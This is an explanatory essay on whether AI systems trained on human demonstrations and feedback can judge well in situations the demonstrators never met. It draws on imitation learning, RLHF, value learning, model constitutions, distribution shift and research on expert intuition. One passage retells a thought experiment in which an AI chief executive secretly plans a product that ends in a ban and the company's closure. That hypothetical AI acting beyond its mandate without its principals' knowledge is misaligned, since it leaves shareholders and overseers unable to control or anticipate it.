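# What human demonstrations can teach an AI about situations the demonstrators never experienced

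## How an AI learns from people, and why that may stop at their experience

AI systems learn much of their behaviour from people. During pretraining, a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, learns to predict text from an enormous collection of writing and picks up a great deal of knowledge. Its developers then train it further to act as they want, relying heavily on demonstrations and feedback. A *demonstration* is a recorded example of a person acting in a situation, such as an expert's answer to a question or a driver's steering on a stretch of road. *Feedback* is a person's rating of something the AI has done, or their choice between two things it has done.

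The people who supply this material have experienced only some situations. Psychologists who study expertise trace much of a professional's quick, confident judgment to *cues*, features of a situation that the professional uses, knowingly or not, to tell what is going on or what to do. People learn cues through experience, so their judgment may fail in situations outside that experience, and an AI that learned from their judgment may fail there too. This worry grows as developers give AI systems more to do, because they might one day hand over decisions that nobody has practice making, such as some about new technologies.

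Suppose a city fire service has recorded its commanders' decisions at several thousand fires, and a developer trains an AI on these records to direct crews. The AI is imaginary, but the developer could train it with any of the methods below.

### Copying people and learning from their ratings

The simplest method is imitation, also called behavioural cloning. Each record pairs a situation with the action the person took. For example, a record might pair smoke under the eaves of a two-storey house with a fire commander's order to send a crew in by the back door. Training adjusts the model's internal settings, θ, to maximise the sum of log π_θ(a | s) over all the records, where s is the situation, a is the commander's action, and π_θ(a | s) is the probability the model gives that action in that situation. The formula doesn't include whether the building stood or the crew came home. The AI learns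 what commanders did, so its orders are only as good as theirs. Rohin Shah's *What is narrow value learning?* (2019) argues that imitation therefore limits an AI's performance to the level of its supervisor.

Learning from ratings, usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, gets around part of that limit. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) divide this method into three steps in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

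1. The model produces outputs and people judge them, most often by picking the better of two. Some research teams have asked raters to compare four outputs at once, or as many as nine, according to Kirk, Bean and colleagues (2023), in *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning*.
2. The developers fit a *reward model*, a second model that imitates the raters. It takes an output and returns a number, and training adjusts those numbers until they predict the raters' choices. In a common version the gap between two scores stands for the log odds that a rater prefers the first output to the second. A lead of 2 points then means that the rater would choose the first output about 88 times in 100.
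3. The developers train the original model by trial and error to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly, usually with a penalty for moving too far from where it started.

Developers often combine the two methods. Kirk and colleagues describe a recipe in which a team may first train the model on ideal demonstrations and then collect comparisons. Human choices still play a part in current systems. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 (2026) lists selecting preferred outputs among the jobs of workers the company engages through outside platforms.

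Ratings can add to what demonstrations teach because people can often recognise a good result that they could not have produced. A commander may see that one plan beats another without being able to devise the better plan. But the reward model still depends on the raters' judgment. During the third step it scores many outputs that no person has seen, and it can only do so by extending the pattern of past ratings. Its scores will repeat the raters' mistakes about any type of fire they misjudged, and it will still produce scores for types of fire they never saw. The formal account in Casper and colleagues assumes a person whose desires match some reward function, which they acknowledge is a simplification. For a fire unlike any the rater has known, there may be no settled function for the reward model to approximate.

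### Narrow and ambitious value learning

*Value learning* means working out what people care about from their demonstrations or feedback, so that an AI can act on it. One family of methods, inverse reinforcement learning, looks for the goals that best explain the recorded behaviour. For example, a fire commander who sends a crew into a burning house when a child is inside, but holds the crew back when the house is empty, reveals something about how commanders weigh lives, risk to the crew and property. An AI that had learned how commanders weigh these, and not just the orders they gave, could in principle give an order that no commander had ever given.

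Researchers have differed on how far such learning should go. Paul Christiano, in *Ambitious vs narrow value learning*, describes two ends of a spectrum. At the narrow end, an AI learns that its user wants an appointment on Tuesday and would rather not inconvenience anyone, or wants to fix a particular bug without introducing new ones. At the ambitious end, it learns the user's preferences about the very long term well enough that it could keep pursuing them after the user's death.

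Shah's definitions differ slightly from Christiano's and are more useful here because they are based on where the AI's behaviour can be relied on. He defines narrow value learning as producing behaviour that people want in some domain, with no expectation that it will generalise to novel circumstances. Imitation is its simplest form. Ambitious value learning, as he defines it in *What is ambitious value learning?* (2018), tries to learn an explicit utility function, a rule that captures what humans care about by assigning a number to every course of events. An AI that maximised such a function could do better for people than they could do for themselves. There is a range between the two kinds. A system that has learned someone's food preferences covers a tiny domain, and one that has learned the same person's life goals covers a far larger one. Once the domain includes every possible situation,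 narrow value learning is almost the same as ambitious value learning.

A narrow firefighting AI would give sensible orders at house and shop fires, which make up most of the records. An ambitious one would have a standard for judging the outcome of any fire, including fires in buildings that nobody has designed yet.

People may have no such criterion to pass on, which is a problem for the ambitious aim. Shah writes that in situations humans have not seen, "we haven't even developed the criteria by which we would evaluate." Christiano similarly points out that an ambitious learner would have to extrapolate to questions about population ethics (how to value the creation of new lives), which kinds of creatures matter, and technologies that no one has foreseen. People are uncertain about such things, and they often give inconsistent answers to even simple questions about their own preferences.

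Christiano nevertheless thinks the narrow approach can handle more than it first appears to. A narrow learner does not have to guess about cases radically different from its training, because it can keep gathering data and asking its users questions as circumstances change. This is an advantage, but the users then have to give good answers about cases that may be as new to them as to the AI.

### What a constitution or model spec adds

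The fire service's records don't explain the reasoning behind each order, and a rater's choice between two plans doesn't explain the rater's reasoning either. Developers can supply some of this reasoning by writing down how an AI should behave and why, as Anthropic does in its constitution and OpenAI does in its Model Spec.

Anthropic began using such documents in training with *Constitutional AI* (2022), an experiment in making an assistant harmless without any human labels on harmful outputs. The researchers used a list of principles instead. The model criticised and revised its own answers, and the researchers trained it on the revisions. In a second phase, a model compared outputs in place of human raters.

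Anthropic has since replaced its list of standalone principles with a long document that gives reasons. *Claude's new constitution* (2026) explains that the company made this change because it wants Claude to apply broad principles in novel situations instead of following specific rules mechanically. Claude itself uses the constitution to write training material, including conversations where the document might be relevant, responses that fit its values, and rankings of possible responses. Part of the constitution's influence therefore still comes through demonstrations and feedback, but a model provides them instead of a person.

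*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) favours judgment over rules, apart from a few absolute prohibitions. Rules are predictable and violations are easy to see, but the people who write rules often fail to anticipate every situation. Good judgment can adapt to new cases, though it is less predictable. One reason given for favouring judgment is a comparison with senior professionals, whom people trust to use judgment based on experience rather than a rigid checklist. This comparison suits ordinary cases, but it gives less support for relying on judgment in cases outside a professional's experience, because that experience is why people trust them.

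OpenAI wrote its Model Spec chiefly for human readers, according to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). The Spec sets out whose instructions prevail when they conflict, which rules nobody can override and how the model should behave by default, with short worked examples, usually of hard cases near a boundary. It describes a target that the models do not fully reach; OpenAI measured 87% compliance for GPT-5.4 Thinking. Two of the several causes OpenAI gives for the gap bear on new situations: no training process can cover every context that arises in real use, and a model can produce the right outputs in training for unintended reasons, then behave differently once the situation changes.

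For the fire AI, the equivalent would be a manual. It might include a rule against keeping crews above a floor whose supports have lost their protection from heat. The rule would determine what to do in such a building, but only if somebody had thought of the case beforehand. The manual could also explain the reason, for example that steel weakens as it heats and a structure can give way while the floors still look sound. That explanation also applies to buildings its author never imagined, provided the AI can work out how.

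### The argument

The worry about experience can be set out as three premises and a conclusion:

1. From demonstrations and feedback an AI learns how people judged the cases they met.
2. People judge well only where experience taught them what the cues mean.
3. In a new situation those cues are missing or mean something else.

*Conclusion:* what the AI learned from people gives it no sound guidance in the new situation.

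AI safety researchers have long worried about *distribution shift*, a difference between the situations an AI was trained on and those it meets in use. In the discussion under *What is ambitious value learning?*, the computer engineer Wei Dai pointed out that "the humans you're learning from will themselves have problems with distributional shifts." Dai was referring to people's values, which would have been different if their life experiences had been different. The three-premise argument applies the same point to their skill.

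*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), a joint paper by Kahneman and Klein, two psychologists from rival schools, supports the second premise. It argues that skilled intuition needs an environment with reliable cues and a chance to learn them. Experienced fire commanders have had that chance with ordinary fires. They can anticipate how flames will spread through a building, notice the signs that a house is likely to collapse and judge when to call for more support. Kahneman and Klein mention that firefighters had no such chance with a burning skyscraper in which the shielding that protects the load-bearing structure from heat has been unexpectedly damaged.

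If the imaginary AI were in charge at that skyscraper, its records would contain orders only from fires its commanders had attended, none of which was like this one (premise 1). The commanders' sense of when a structure is about to fail came from buildings that fail in familiar ways (premise 2). Here the familiar signs may come too late or not at all, and a floor that would be safe in an ordinary fire may be close to collapse (premise 3). The AI would still give an order, because a model trained by imitation gives some probability to every possible action in any situation, and a reward model will score any plan. It might keep the crew on the upper floors because commanders kept their crews inside at fires with similar smoke and nobody was hurt, and the order would look to the crew like any good one.

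The argument is about what the AI learned from the commanders. An AI that had also read engineering textbooks in pretraining might know a good deal about hot steel, but according to the argument, it still could not learn from the commanders' decisions and ratings what to do with that knowledge.

Even with this limit, the conclusion is strong, and it follows only if each premise holds in a strong form. An AI may learn more from the examples than a list of verdicts. People may have ways of judging well that do not depend on familiar cues. A new situation may also be only partly new. In the skyscraper, smoke still rises and people still can't use a blocked stairwell.

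- Premise 3 comes under test first, with an account of what makes a situation new and of how much of the old can survive in it.
- Premise 2 is at stake in the three sections after that, which cover how skilled intuition works, how experts perform in unfamiliar cases and whether deliberate analysis does better than intuition.
- Premise 1 is at stake in the sections on inferring what people value and on teaching an AI the reasons behind the examples.
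- The sections on asking people about cases they have never met, and on when an AI should ask or hold back, turn to the conclusion and to what a developer can do where it holds.

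## What makes a situation new

According to premise 3, the cues that people learned from experience are missing or mean something else in a new situation. Whether that is true depends first on who the situation is new to. A situation is *new to the AI* if nothing like it appears in the training data, and *new to people* if the demonstrators never experienced anything like it. A fire in a hotel kitchen might be new to the fire AI only because nobody recorded one, though any commander in the city would know how to fight it. Premise 3 is about people's experience, so it doesn't apply to that fire.

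Distribution shift is a difference between the mix of situations in the training data, P, and the mix the AI meets in use, Q. The AI's average loss, a measure of how badly it does, is equal under Q to its average loss under P plus an extra term for the change from P to Q. More training data from P improves performance under P but may not shrink the extra term. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, describes the task of theorists as the modest one of stating the assumptions under which the extra term stays small.

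### How small mistakes compound

An AI that copies people can cause a distribution shift through its own mistakes. Suppose the fire AI orders a ladder truck to park on the wrong side of a building. The fire then develops in a way the commanders never saw, because they would have parked the truck properly. The AI's records contain nothing like this, so its next order is more likely to be wrong too.

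*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives an upper limit on how badly a copier can do. A task has T steps, each with a loss between 0 and 1. In the situations the demonstrator meets, the copier chooses a different action with probability e. The copier's total loss is then at most the demonstrator's total loss plus e × T². The T is squared because the copier has T chances to make its first mistake, and that mistake can spoil all the remaining steps.

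With e = 0.01 and T = 100, the expected extra cost would be 0.01 × 100 = 1 if each mistake affected only its own step. The bound is 0.01 × 100² = 100. No step can cost more than 1, so the total can't exceed 100 anyway, and the bound adds no information at this length.

A simple model gives a more useful figure. Suppose the copier has a 1 in 100 chance of erring at each step until its first error, and gets every step wrong after that. The chance that it has gone wrong by step t is 1 − 0.99^t, which adds up to about 37 wrong steps over a 100-step task. The total is about 0.5 over 10 steps and about 2 over 20, so doubling the length of a short task makes the number of wrong steps nearly four times as large. On longer tasks, doubling the length multiplies the number by less, because it is closer to its maximum of every step being wrong.

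In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) proved that when a copier is trained with the imitation formula given earlier, its shortfall relative to the demonstrator need grow only in proportion to T, rather than T squared, under certain conditions. The demonstrator must always act the same way in the same situation, and the copier must apply one policy throughout and be capable of matching the demonstrator exactly. The last condition may matter most. Experiments with simulated walking bodies in *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) suggest that errors compound mainly because the copier can't represent what the demonstrator does, and less because it has seen too few examples. But in continuous control, such as moving a robot arm, errors can compound exponentially, faster than quadratically, according to *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential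 Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025).

### DAgger, and what it can't supply

Ross and colleagues also proposed a remedy, DAgger, which is short for Dataset Aggregation. It works in rounds.

1. The developers train a copier on the demonstrator's records.
2. The copier acts, perhaps with the demonstrator taking some of the turns, and the developers record every situation it reaches.
3. The demonstrator labels each of those situations with the action they would have taken.
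4. The developers add the labels to the records, retrain the copier on everything and repeat.

The fire service could run the AI in a simulator. When the AI parked the truck badly, a commander would give the order they would give in that situation. The records would then include recoveries from mistakes that commanders don't make.

With DAgger, the extra cost is roughly u × e × T, where e is now the error rate on situations the copier itself reaches, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards. If a commander can correct the mistake within two steps, u is about 2, and the extra cost in the example above falls to about 2. If the mistake has trapped a crew, u may be as large as T, in which case the advantage disappears.

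Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, used DAgger to train small language models to fix software, with a larger model as the teacher instead of a human demonstrator. The teacher took a shrinking share of the turns but labelled every turn, including the student's. On SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of real software problems, a student with 4 billion parameters solved 27.3% of the tasks, compared with 22.9% after plain imitation. A student with 8 billion solved 29.8%, compared with 23.4%. They also measured how far the smaller student's choices differed from the teacher's in situations the student had reached by itself. Under plain imitation this gap narrowed at first and later widened, while under DAgger it stayed small. *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (2025) describes a related method in which the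 student starts a task and the expert finishes it.

All the labels in DAgger come from the demonstrator. If the simulator showed a commander an unfamiliar situation, such as a skyscraper whose steel had lost its shielding, the commander would still give some order, and the AI would learn it like any other. The mathematical analysis has the same limit, because it compares the AI's performance with the demonstrator's. DAgger can therefore deal with situations that are new only to the AI, but it can't add knowledge the demonstrator lacks.

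### Surface and structure

Cases that are new to people differ in how much of their experience still applies. In the easiest ones, the surface details are new but the underlying structure is familiar. Fire commanders may never have seen a hotel decorated as a space station, but it still has ordinary walls and stairwells, and its closed doors still hold back smoke. A moral example is a fraudster who uses AI to imitate a grandson's voice and talk a pensioner out of her savings. The technique is new, but people need no new principle to see that this is theft. The simplest example comes from Stuart Armstrong, a researcher who studies how an AI should extend its concepts to new situations. He says in AXRP's podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* that a car painted a new colour is still a car.

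The reverse, when a situation looks familiar but its structure has changed, is more dangerous because people have little reason to doubt their judgment. Kahneman and Klein's damaged skyscraper is an example, and New York's fire chiefs faced two such buildings on September 11, 2001. Officials were used to high-rise fires that leave the building standing however far they spread, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A Weapon Unfathomed* (2001). The 9/11 Commission found that senior chiefs thought the upper floors might eventually collapse in part, but not soon, and that "[n]o one anticipated the possibility of a total collapse." The department's leading expert on building collapses was assessing the towers' stability when the first one fell and killed him.

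This error came from engineers' assurances as well as from experience. The Los Angeles Times reported that engineers had told officials for years that the towers could survive a crash by a Boeing 707. The project engineer acknowledged afterwards that the designers had considered the impact of a plane but not its burning fuel.

Some of the chiefs' judgments were also good. They saw several floors on fire, each about an acre, and concluded that no force they had could put it out, so they decided very early to rescue people rather than fight the fire. Before the second plane struck, they also asked for the South Tower to be evacuated, because they judged that the first impact had made the whole complex unsafe. The size of a fire was still a good guide to how much water it would need, even though the chiefs' experience of high-rise fires was no longer a good guide to whether the building would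 stay up. Premise 3 can therefore be true of one cue and false of another at the same fire.

For a moral example, suppose someone gives a worried friend the ordinary, harmless advice to move her savings to another bank. If an AI gave the same honest advice to ten million of her bank's customers on the same morning, the bank might fail, even though each conversation would look just like the one between friends.

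### Outcomes that nobody has met

Sometimes an outcome is unprecedented but plainly bad or good. Suppose a fire in a laboratory threatens to release a gas that would make the city uninhabitable for a century. No fire commander has seen this happen, so none would know from experience which tactic is most likely to contain the gas. But they would all agree that losing the laboratory is better than losing the city. Nobody has seen a machine that could keep a person in agony for a thousand years, or a pill that cures dementia overnight, but people can still judge that the machine would be bad and the pill good.

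In these cases people can judge the outcomes but lack cues about which action leads to which outcome. A demonstration at the laboratory would be worth little, because the commander would be guessing. The commander's rating could still be sound if someone else, perhaps a chemist or an AI that knows chemistry, had worked out the result of each tactic and the commander was choosing between descriptions of those results. This only works when one outcome is clearly better than the others. If the only way to contain the gas was to seal the doors with forty staff inside, commanders might well disagree.

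### When people have no settled standard

The hardest cases are those that people do not yet have criteria for judging. Suppose the fire is at a cryonics facility, where customers have paid to have their bodies frozen after death in the hope that future doctors will revive them. A commander has to decide how much risk a crew should take to save the bodies. The commander may understand the fire perfectly but not know whether the bodies count as patients or as remains.

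Stuart Armstrong's *Beyond the human training distribution* imagines a moral case of this kind. An AI chief executive has learned from examples of good and bad business decisions and their effects on the share price. The AI switches the company to making semi-sentient teddy bears, grown partly from cloned human brain tissue, and hands out prototypes at the shareholders' meeting. The public is appalled, the government bans further production, and the company closes for good, leaving the shareholders with the only such teddies in existence. The teddies are supportive listeners and very good at running their owners' social media accounts. The owners gain status from having them, and the AI had planned all of this from the start, including the ban and the closure.

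Armstrong designed the story to fall outside the experience of both the AI and its builders, and to be neither clearly ideal nor clearly disastrous. He says he would himself need to think more and find out more, for example about whether the teddies suffer.

The story's first surprise is that the AI gave the shareholders something of value while the share price went to zero. People can assess this by comparing what the teddies are worth to their owners with what the shares were worth. The second is that the AI made the teddies at all. To judge whether that was right, people would have to compare the teddies to things like pets, servants or human tissue used in medicine, and Armstrong accepts that their verdict might depend on which comparison came to mind first. He calls values in such cases "under- (but not un-)defined". People's answers vary, but most are not stupid. Hardly anyone would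 conclude, for instance, that hacking the share-price display is the right way to serve shareholders.

*Concept extrapolation* is Armstrong's term for extending a concept to a situation where its old definition breaks down. In the AXRP interview, he explains that some concepts have a single recognisable successor, as the concept of energy did after relativity, while others have several. The everyday idea of temperature led both to a precise quantity in physics and to the study of how warm people feel. His moral example is the extension of "all men are created equal" to votes for women. This is encouraging evidence that people can extend a value a long way, but people today judge the change a success by standards that it helped to form. The example also does not show whether the people who started the change would have endorsed the result.

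An AI first has to notice that its examples allow more than one reading. Armstrong describes a set of pictures in which every smiling face is labeled with the word "happy" and every other face with the word "sad". An AI rewarded for "happy" pictures could be learning about faces or about text. When it sees a smiling face with "sad" written on it, it should consider both as things its reward might mean. Programs trained on a video game called CoinRun failed at this. In training, the coin was always at the far right of the level, so they learned to run to the right, and they ran past the coin when researchers moved it.

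When several readings remain, Armstrong suggests combining them cautiously, for instance by adding the logarithms of their scores. Suppose one reading gives plan A 100 points and another gives it 1, while both give plan B 30. Plan A wins on the plain total, by 101 to 60. With base-10 logarithms, plan B wins by about 2.95 to 2, because a very low score on either reading sharply lowers the total. The method fails when two readings are exact opposites, since no plan then scores well on both. Daniel Filan, the interviewer, raised a similar case, in which the wish for a high bank balance might extend to new circumstances as a wish for a low one. Armstrong replied that an AI should ignore such reversals unless something in the person's behaviour points to one.

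Armstrong knows of no theory that proves concept extrapolation possible or impossible, and he thinks experiments will settle more than theory will.

### What learning theory guarantees

The standard guarantees in learning theory assume that training cases and later cases come from the same distribution. Under that assumption, a rule that fits enough training examples will probably fit most new cases too. *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Aaronson, Lee and Li, 2026) shows that such guarantees can still hold when the two distributions differ somewhat. If every type of case that is common in use was at least a tenth as common in training, roughly ten times as many examples will make up for the difference, but no number of examples will make up for a type of case that never occurred in training.

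One illustration is a program that learns to tell cats from dogs using photographs in which the top-left pixel is always red. At least two rules fit every photograph. The program could identify the animal, or it could identify the animal when the pixel is red and give the opposite answer when it is yellow. This is an example of *underdetermination*, in which several rules fit all the examples but disagree about new cases. The philosopher Nelson Goodman posed the same puzzle in 1946 with the invented colour "grue", which in one version means green until a certain date and blue afterwards. Every emerald seen so far is as much evidence that emeralds are grue as that they are green.

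Aaronson and colleagues answer by preferring rules that depend on few features. They prove that such a rule, once it fits enough examples, will carry over to a new distribution if the features used by the learned rule and by the true rule are distributed as they were in training, even if everything else changes completely. The hotel dressed as a space station is close to an informal example of this result. The result does not apply to the towers, where the state of the steel's shielding was relevant and had changed.

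They also showed in an experiment why ordinary testing can miss the problem. They trained models on census data to predict whether people in California earned more than $50,000, then tested them on people in Texas. A model using about 100 features was 86.8% accurate in Texas, and one using about 700 was 77.3% accurate. Both were about 87.5% accurate on Californians left out of the training data, so a test in California would not have revealed that the second model was much worse in Texas.

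*Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, October 2026) addresses alignment directly, starting from the example of self-driving cars that imitate human drivers. Such a car can improve its average score by predicting ordinary driving more accurately while getting worse at rare hazards, because the hazards hardly affect the average. The paper's framework, *Aligned-PAC*, replaces the single score with many separate requirements, each with its own loss measure, distribution of cases and threshold for acceptable performance. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", the usual form of guarantee in learning theory.) Doing better than the threshold on one requirement can't make up for failing another.

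The simplest guarantee comes from testing the AI after training. The developer draws requirements at random and tests the AI on new cases for each. Suppose the AI misses more than 5% of all requirements by more than 0.1, on a loss scale from 0 to 1. By the guarantee's formula, testing 120 requirements with 35 cases each would be enough to limit its chance of passing every test to at most 5%.

This guarantee assumes that the developer draws the requirements independently from one fixed distribution that represents what people want. If the developer adjusts the AI in response to the exam, they can no longer rely on that result. A second guarantee covers training. It assumes that some single model satisfies almost every requirement with room to spare, and that the learning procedure reliably finds a nearly optimal model however the developer weights the requirements. It covers only the requirements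 used in training, and Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua leave open when success on those will extend to others.

For the fire AI, a person or a program that generates requirements would have had to write one about damaged shielding. Even an AI that passed the exam could fail at the towers, because the damaged skyscraper might be among the 5%. At the cryonics facility, the problem arises earlier, because nobody knows what threshold is acceptable.

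### Where premise 3 holds

Premise 3 is false for the hotel dressed as a space station and the imitated grandson. The useful cues are still present and mean the same thing as before, so an AI that fails in such a case has learned the wrong features from good guidance.

The premise fits the towers and the bank, where a cue that people had good reason to trust was no longer reliable. More demonstrations from the same people would only have repeated the mistake.

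Commanders at the burning laboratory lack cues for choosing an action, but they can still judge the results. Their feedback on outcomes may therefore be useful even when their demonstrations are not.

The cryonics facility and the teddies fit the premise least well, because people lack a criterion in those cases, and skill at reading the situation wouldn't supply one. The argument's conclusion still has some force, because an AI can't copy a settled judgment that nobody has made, though it can learn which answers almost everyone would reject.

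How unfamiliar a case looks is a poor guide to which of these it is. An AI that measured novelty by comparing appearances with its records might ask for help it didn't need at the hotel and keep giving orders in the tower.

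## How skilled intuition works and what it depends on

According to premise 2, people judge well only where experience has taught them what the cues mean. The premise comes from research on *skilled intuition*, the ability to judge a situation immediately by recognising it from experience. Psychologists developed much of the theory by studying chess players, then found similar skills in fire commanders, nurses and other professionals.

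### Intuition as recognition

Herbert Simon gave the theory its best-known statement in *What Is an "Explanation" of Behavior?* (1992). A cue in the situation reminds the expert of something stored in memory, and that memory contains the answer. "Intuition is nothing more and nothing less than recognition," he wrote. People recognize a friend's face at once but can't describe it well enough for a stranger to pick the friend out of a crowd, and experts have the same trouble explaining their hunches.

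Simon modelled the expert's memory as a large set of rules that together work like an indexed encyclopedia. Each rule pairs a condition with an action. When a doctor notices some symptoms, a diagnosis comes to mind, and the diagnosis leads to what the doctor knows about treatment.

The chess research began with the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot, who found that masters examined no more moves than weaker players, but examined better ones. Masters could also look at a position for five seconds and then rebuild it almost perfectly. In *Perception in Chess* (1973), Chase and Simon repeated this test with a master, a good amateur and a beginner. From positions in real games, with about 25 pieces on the board, the master placed about 16 pieces correctly, the amateur 8 and the beginner 4. When they scattered the pieces at random, the master did no better than the others, and all three did worse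 than the beginner had done on real positions. The master's advantage therefore came from seeing familiar groups of pieces, or *chunks*, rather than from a better general memory.

Three players is a tiny sample, but later experiments with more players found much the same result. Kahneman and Klein cite an estimate that a chess master knows 50,000 to 100,000 patterns and needs about ten years of serious play to learn them. Nobody has counted these patterns, and Gobet writes in *Chunks* that the figure of 50,000 came from computer simulations and mathematical extrapolation.

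Dennis Holding thought the estimated number of patterns was far too high, because a player might store a pattern once and recognise it in either colour and anywhere on the board. Gobet and Simon (1996), in *Recall of Random and Distorted Chess Positions*, tested this by showing 25 players mirror images of chess positions. Flipping a position preserves all the attacks and defences, and almost always the best play. Masters still recalled only 62.9% of the pieces when left and right were swapped, compared with 77.3% when they were not. A computer program that stored every pattern with its exact location showed a drop of about the same size, so Gobet and Simon kept the higher estimate.

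The flipped board has a familiar structure under a new surface, like the hotel dressed as a space station. The masters lost some of their skill on it, even though nothing important about the position had changed. Most of their skill carried over, and they still remembered more of a flipped board than the next-strongest group remembered of a normal one. These experiments measured memory, however, and a player who remembers fewer pieces may still find the right move.

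Simon's evidence about how chess masters choose moves came from exhibitions in which a master plays many weaker opponents at once. The master has almost no time to look ahead and chooses moves mainly by recognition, yet plays only a little worse than in a tournament. Simon saw no conflict between intuition and analysis, since a master in a tournament uses both.

### A first option and a mental test

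The psychologist Gary Klein wanted to know how fire commanders choose between options when they have less than a minute. He and his team expected commanders to narrow the choice to two options and compare them. *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco, 1988) reports the team's interviews with 26 officers, who had 23 years' experience on average, about difficult incidents they had handled. The officers rarely compared options, and most said they had not been aware of making a decision at all.

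The *recognition-primed decision model* is the team's account of what the officers did instead.

1. The commander recognises the situation as typical of a kind they know. Recognition brings with it some goals, some expectations about what will happen next, and a usual response.
2. The commander imagines carrying out that response here, looking for anything that would go wrong.
3. If the imagined response works, the commander gives the order. If it has a flaw, the commander tries to fix it.
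4. If the flaw won't go away, the commander drops the response, takes the next most typical one and imagines that.

In one incident, a semi-conscious woman was hanging face down from the metal supports of a highway sign. The commander considered three devices in less than a minute. He first thought of the standard rescue harness, but it fastens from the front, and he could picture the danger of turning her over. He rejected a second standard device, a strap, for the same reason. Then he thought of the belts that firefighters use to clip themselves to ladders, which fasten from behind.

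The belt was made to fit over a firefighter's thick coat, so the woman, who was slender, slipped through it and fell. Luckily, a crew on a ladder below caught her. The commander realised afterwards that he could have tied a rope to her wrists. His first two ideas came from experience, and he correctly rejected them after imagining how they would go. But when he imagined using the belt, which nobody had tried in such a rescue, he missed the problem.

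Klein and colleagues identified 156 points at which an officer could have done something else. Of these, 134 came from ordinary incidents, and officers relied on recognition at 117 of them. The other 22 came from a fire at an oil pumping station that burned for a week and was unlike anything the local firefighters had seen. There they relied on recognition only 10 times. More often they debated options as a group or had to invent them, and eventually they brought in consultants. This fits the theory, although the firefighters at the pumping station also had more time to talk.

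The study describes how commanders decide but gives little evidence that they decide well. The team did not set out to judge whether the decisions were correct. It relied on officers' memories of incidents, some of them years old, and interviewers often had to suggest the alternatives an officer had supposedly passed over.

### Valid cues and the chance to learn them

If intuition is recognition, it can only be as good as the patterns in memory. Kahneman and Klein infer that skilled intuition requires an environment with valid cues and an adequate opportunity to learn them, which means long practice with quick, unambiguous feedback.

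They call an environment highly valid if objectively identifiable cues have stable relationships to later events or to the results of possible actions. The person making the judgment need not be able to name the cues. One officer in Klein's study pulled his crew off a factory roof because it felt spongy. Nobody can put that feeling into words for a beginner, who may think every roof feels spongy, but the sponginess was real and accompanied a fire burning underneath.

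An environment can be valid and still leave much to chance. Kahneman and Klein give poker and warfare as examples. Suppose a poker player has learned to recognise hands that win 60% of the time, and bets one dollar at even odds on each. The player will lose about 40 of every 100 bets, but will be ahead after 100 bets about 97% of the time. The cues reliably identify good bets, but they can't show which of those bets will win. One fire, whether it went well or badly, is therefore too little evidence to judge a commander's skill.

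Some environments have almost no validity. Any public information that predicted a share's price would already have changed the price, so a trader has no predictive cues to learn from. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected political experts' long-term forecasts for years and found them no more accurate than those of untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein attribute this to the task rather than the experts, because large historical changes can depend on small accidents, such as a future dictator being conceived male rather than female.

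How much practice people need varies widely. A child learns to tell dogs from cats after seeing a few, while a chess master may need 10,000 hours. Commanders also learn from fires they have imagined or talked over with colleagues. *Unpacking Intuition* conjectures that if intuition is a type of recognition memory, virtual simulation could improve it enormously. That would help with rare fires that engineers understand. For fires that nobody understands, the simulator's designers would have to guess which cues to include, and commanders would learn those guesses.

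Meeting both conditions may not be enough either. Baseball scouts had plenty of opportunity to learn which young players would succeed, but Kahneman and Klein note that many still gave too much weight to how a player looked.

### When experience teaches the wrong lesson

Feedback can also mislead. The psychologist Robin Hogarth calls an environment *wicked* if its feedback is missing or biased, and *kind* if its feedback is accurate. A weather forecaster works in a kind environment, because tomorrow's weather shows whether today's forecast was right.

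Hogarth's most memorable example of a wicked learning environment is a hospital physician in the early twentieth century who often sensed that a patient was about to develop typhoid. He checked each hunch by feeling the patient's tongue, and he didn't wash his hands between patients. Many of them did develop typhoid, because he was infecting them. Each new case seemed to confirm his intuition, so more experience would only have made him more confident in it.

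An AI trained on this physician's records would learn to examine tongues. It would also learn to predict typhoid quite accurately, as long as he kept doing the rounds. The records would not show that his examinations caused the disease, and his colleagues, if asked, would have rated his diagnoses highly.

### Which professionals have skill, and at what

Shanteau's *Competence in experts* (1992) argued that researchers had disagreed about experts partly because they had studied different kinds of expert. Those who doubted experts had mostly studied people who predict human behaviour, such as clinical psychologists, while those who admired them had studied fields such as physics, where the subject matter stays the same. Kahneman and Klein report his lists of professions.

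| Performance of experienced people | Professions |
|---|---|
| Good | Livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, soil judges, chess masters, physicists, mathematicians, accountants, grain inspectors, photo interpreters, insurance analysts |
| Poor | Stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, college admissions officers, court judges, personnel selectors, intelligence analysts |
| Good at some tasks, poor at others | Nurses, physicians, auditors |

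The professions in the first row tend to have predictable outcomes, repeated tasks and good feedback. Most in the second row involve judging what people will do or what they deserve. Developers often want an AI to learn this kind of judgment.

Kahneman and Klein think it is normal for professionals to have *fractionated expertise*, meaning they are skilled at some of their tasks but not others. An auditor may be excellent at checking unpaid invoices and poor at noticing fraud. A financial analyst may know whether a company will sell its products but not whether its shares are cheap. Weather forecasters predict temperature better than hail. Job titles don't show which tasks a person is skilled at, so a developer who hires experts to write demonstrations will get skilled and unskilled judgments from the same people, in the same format.

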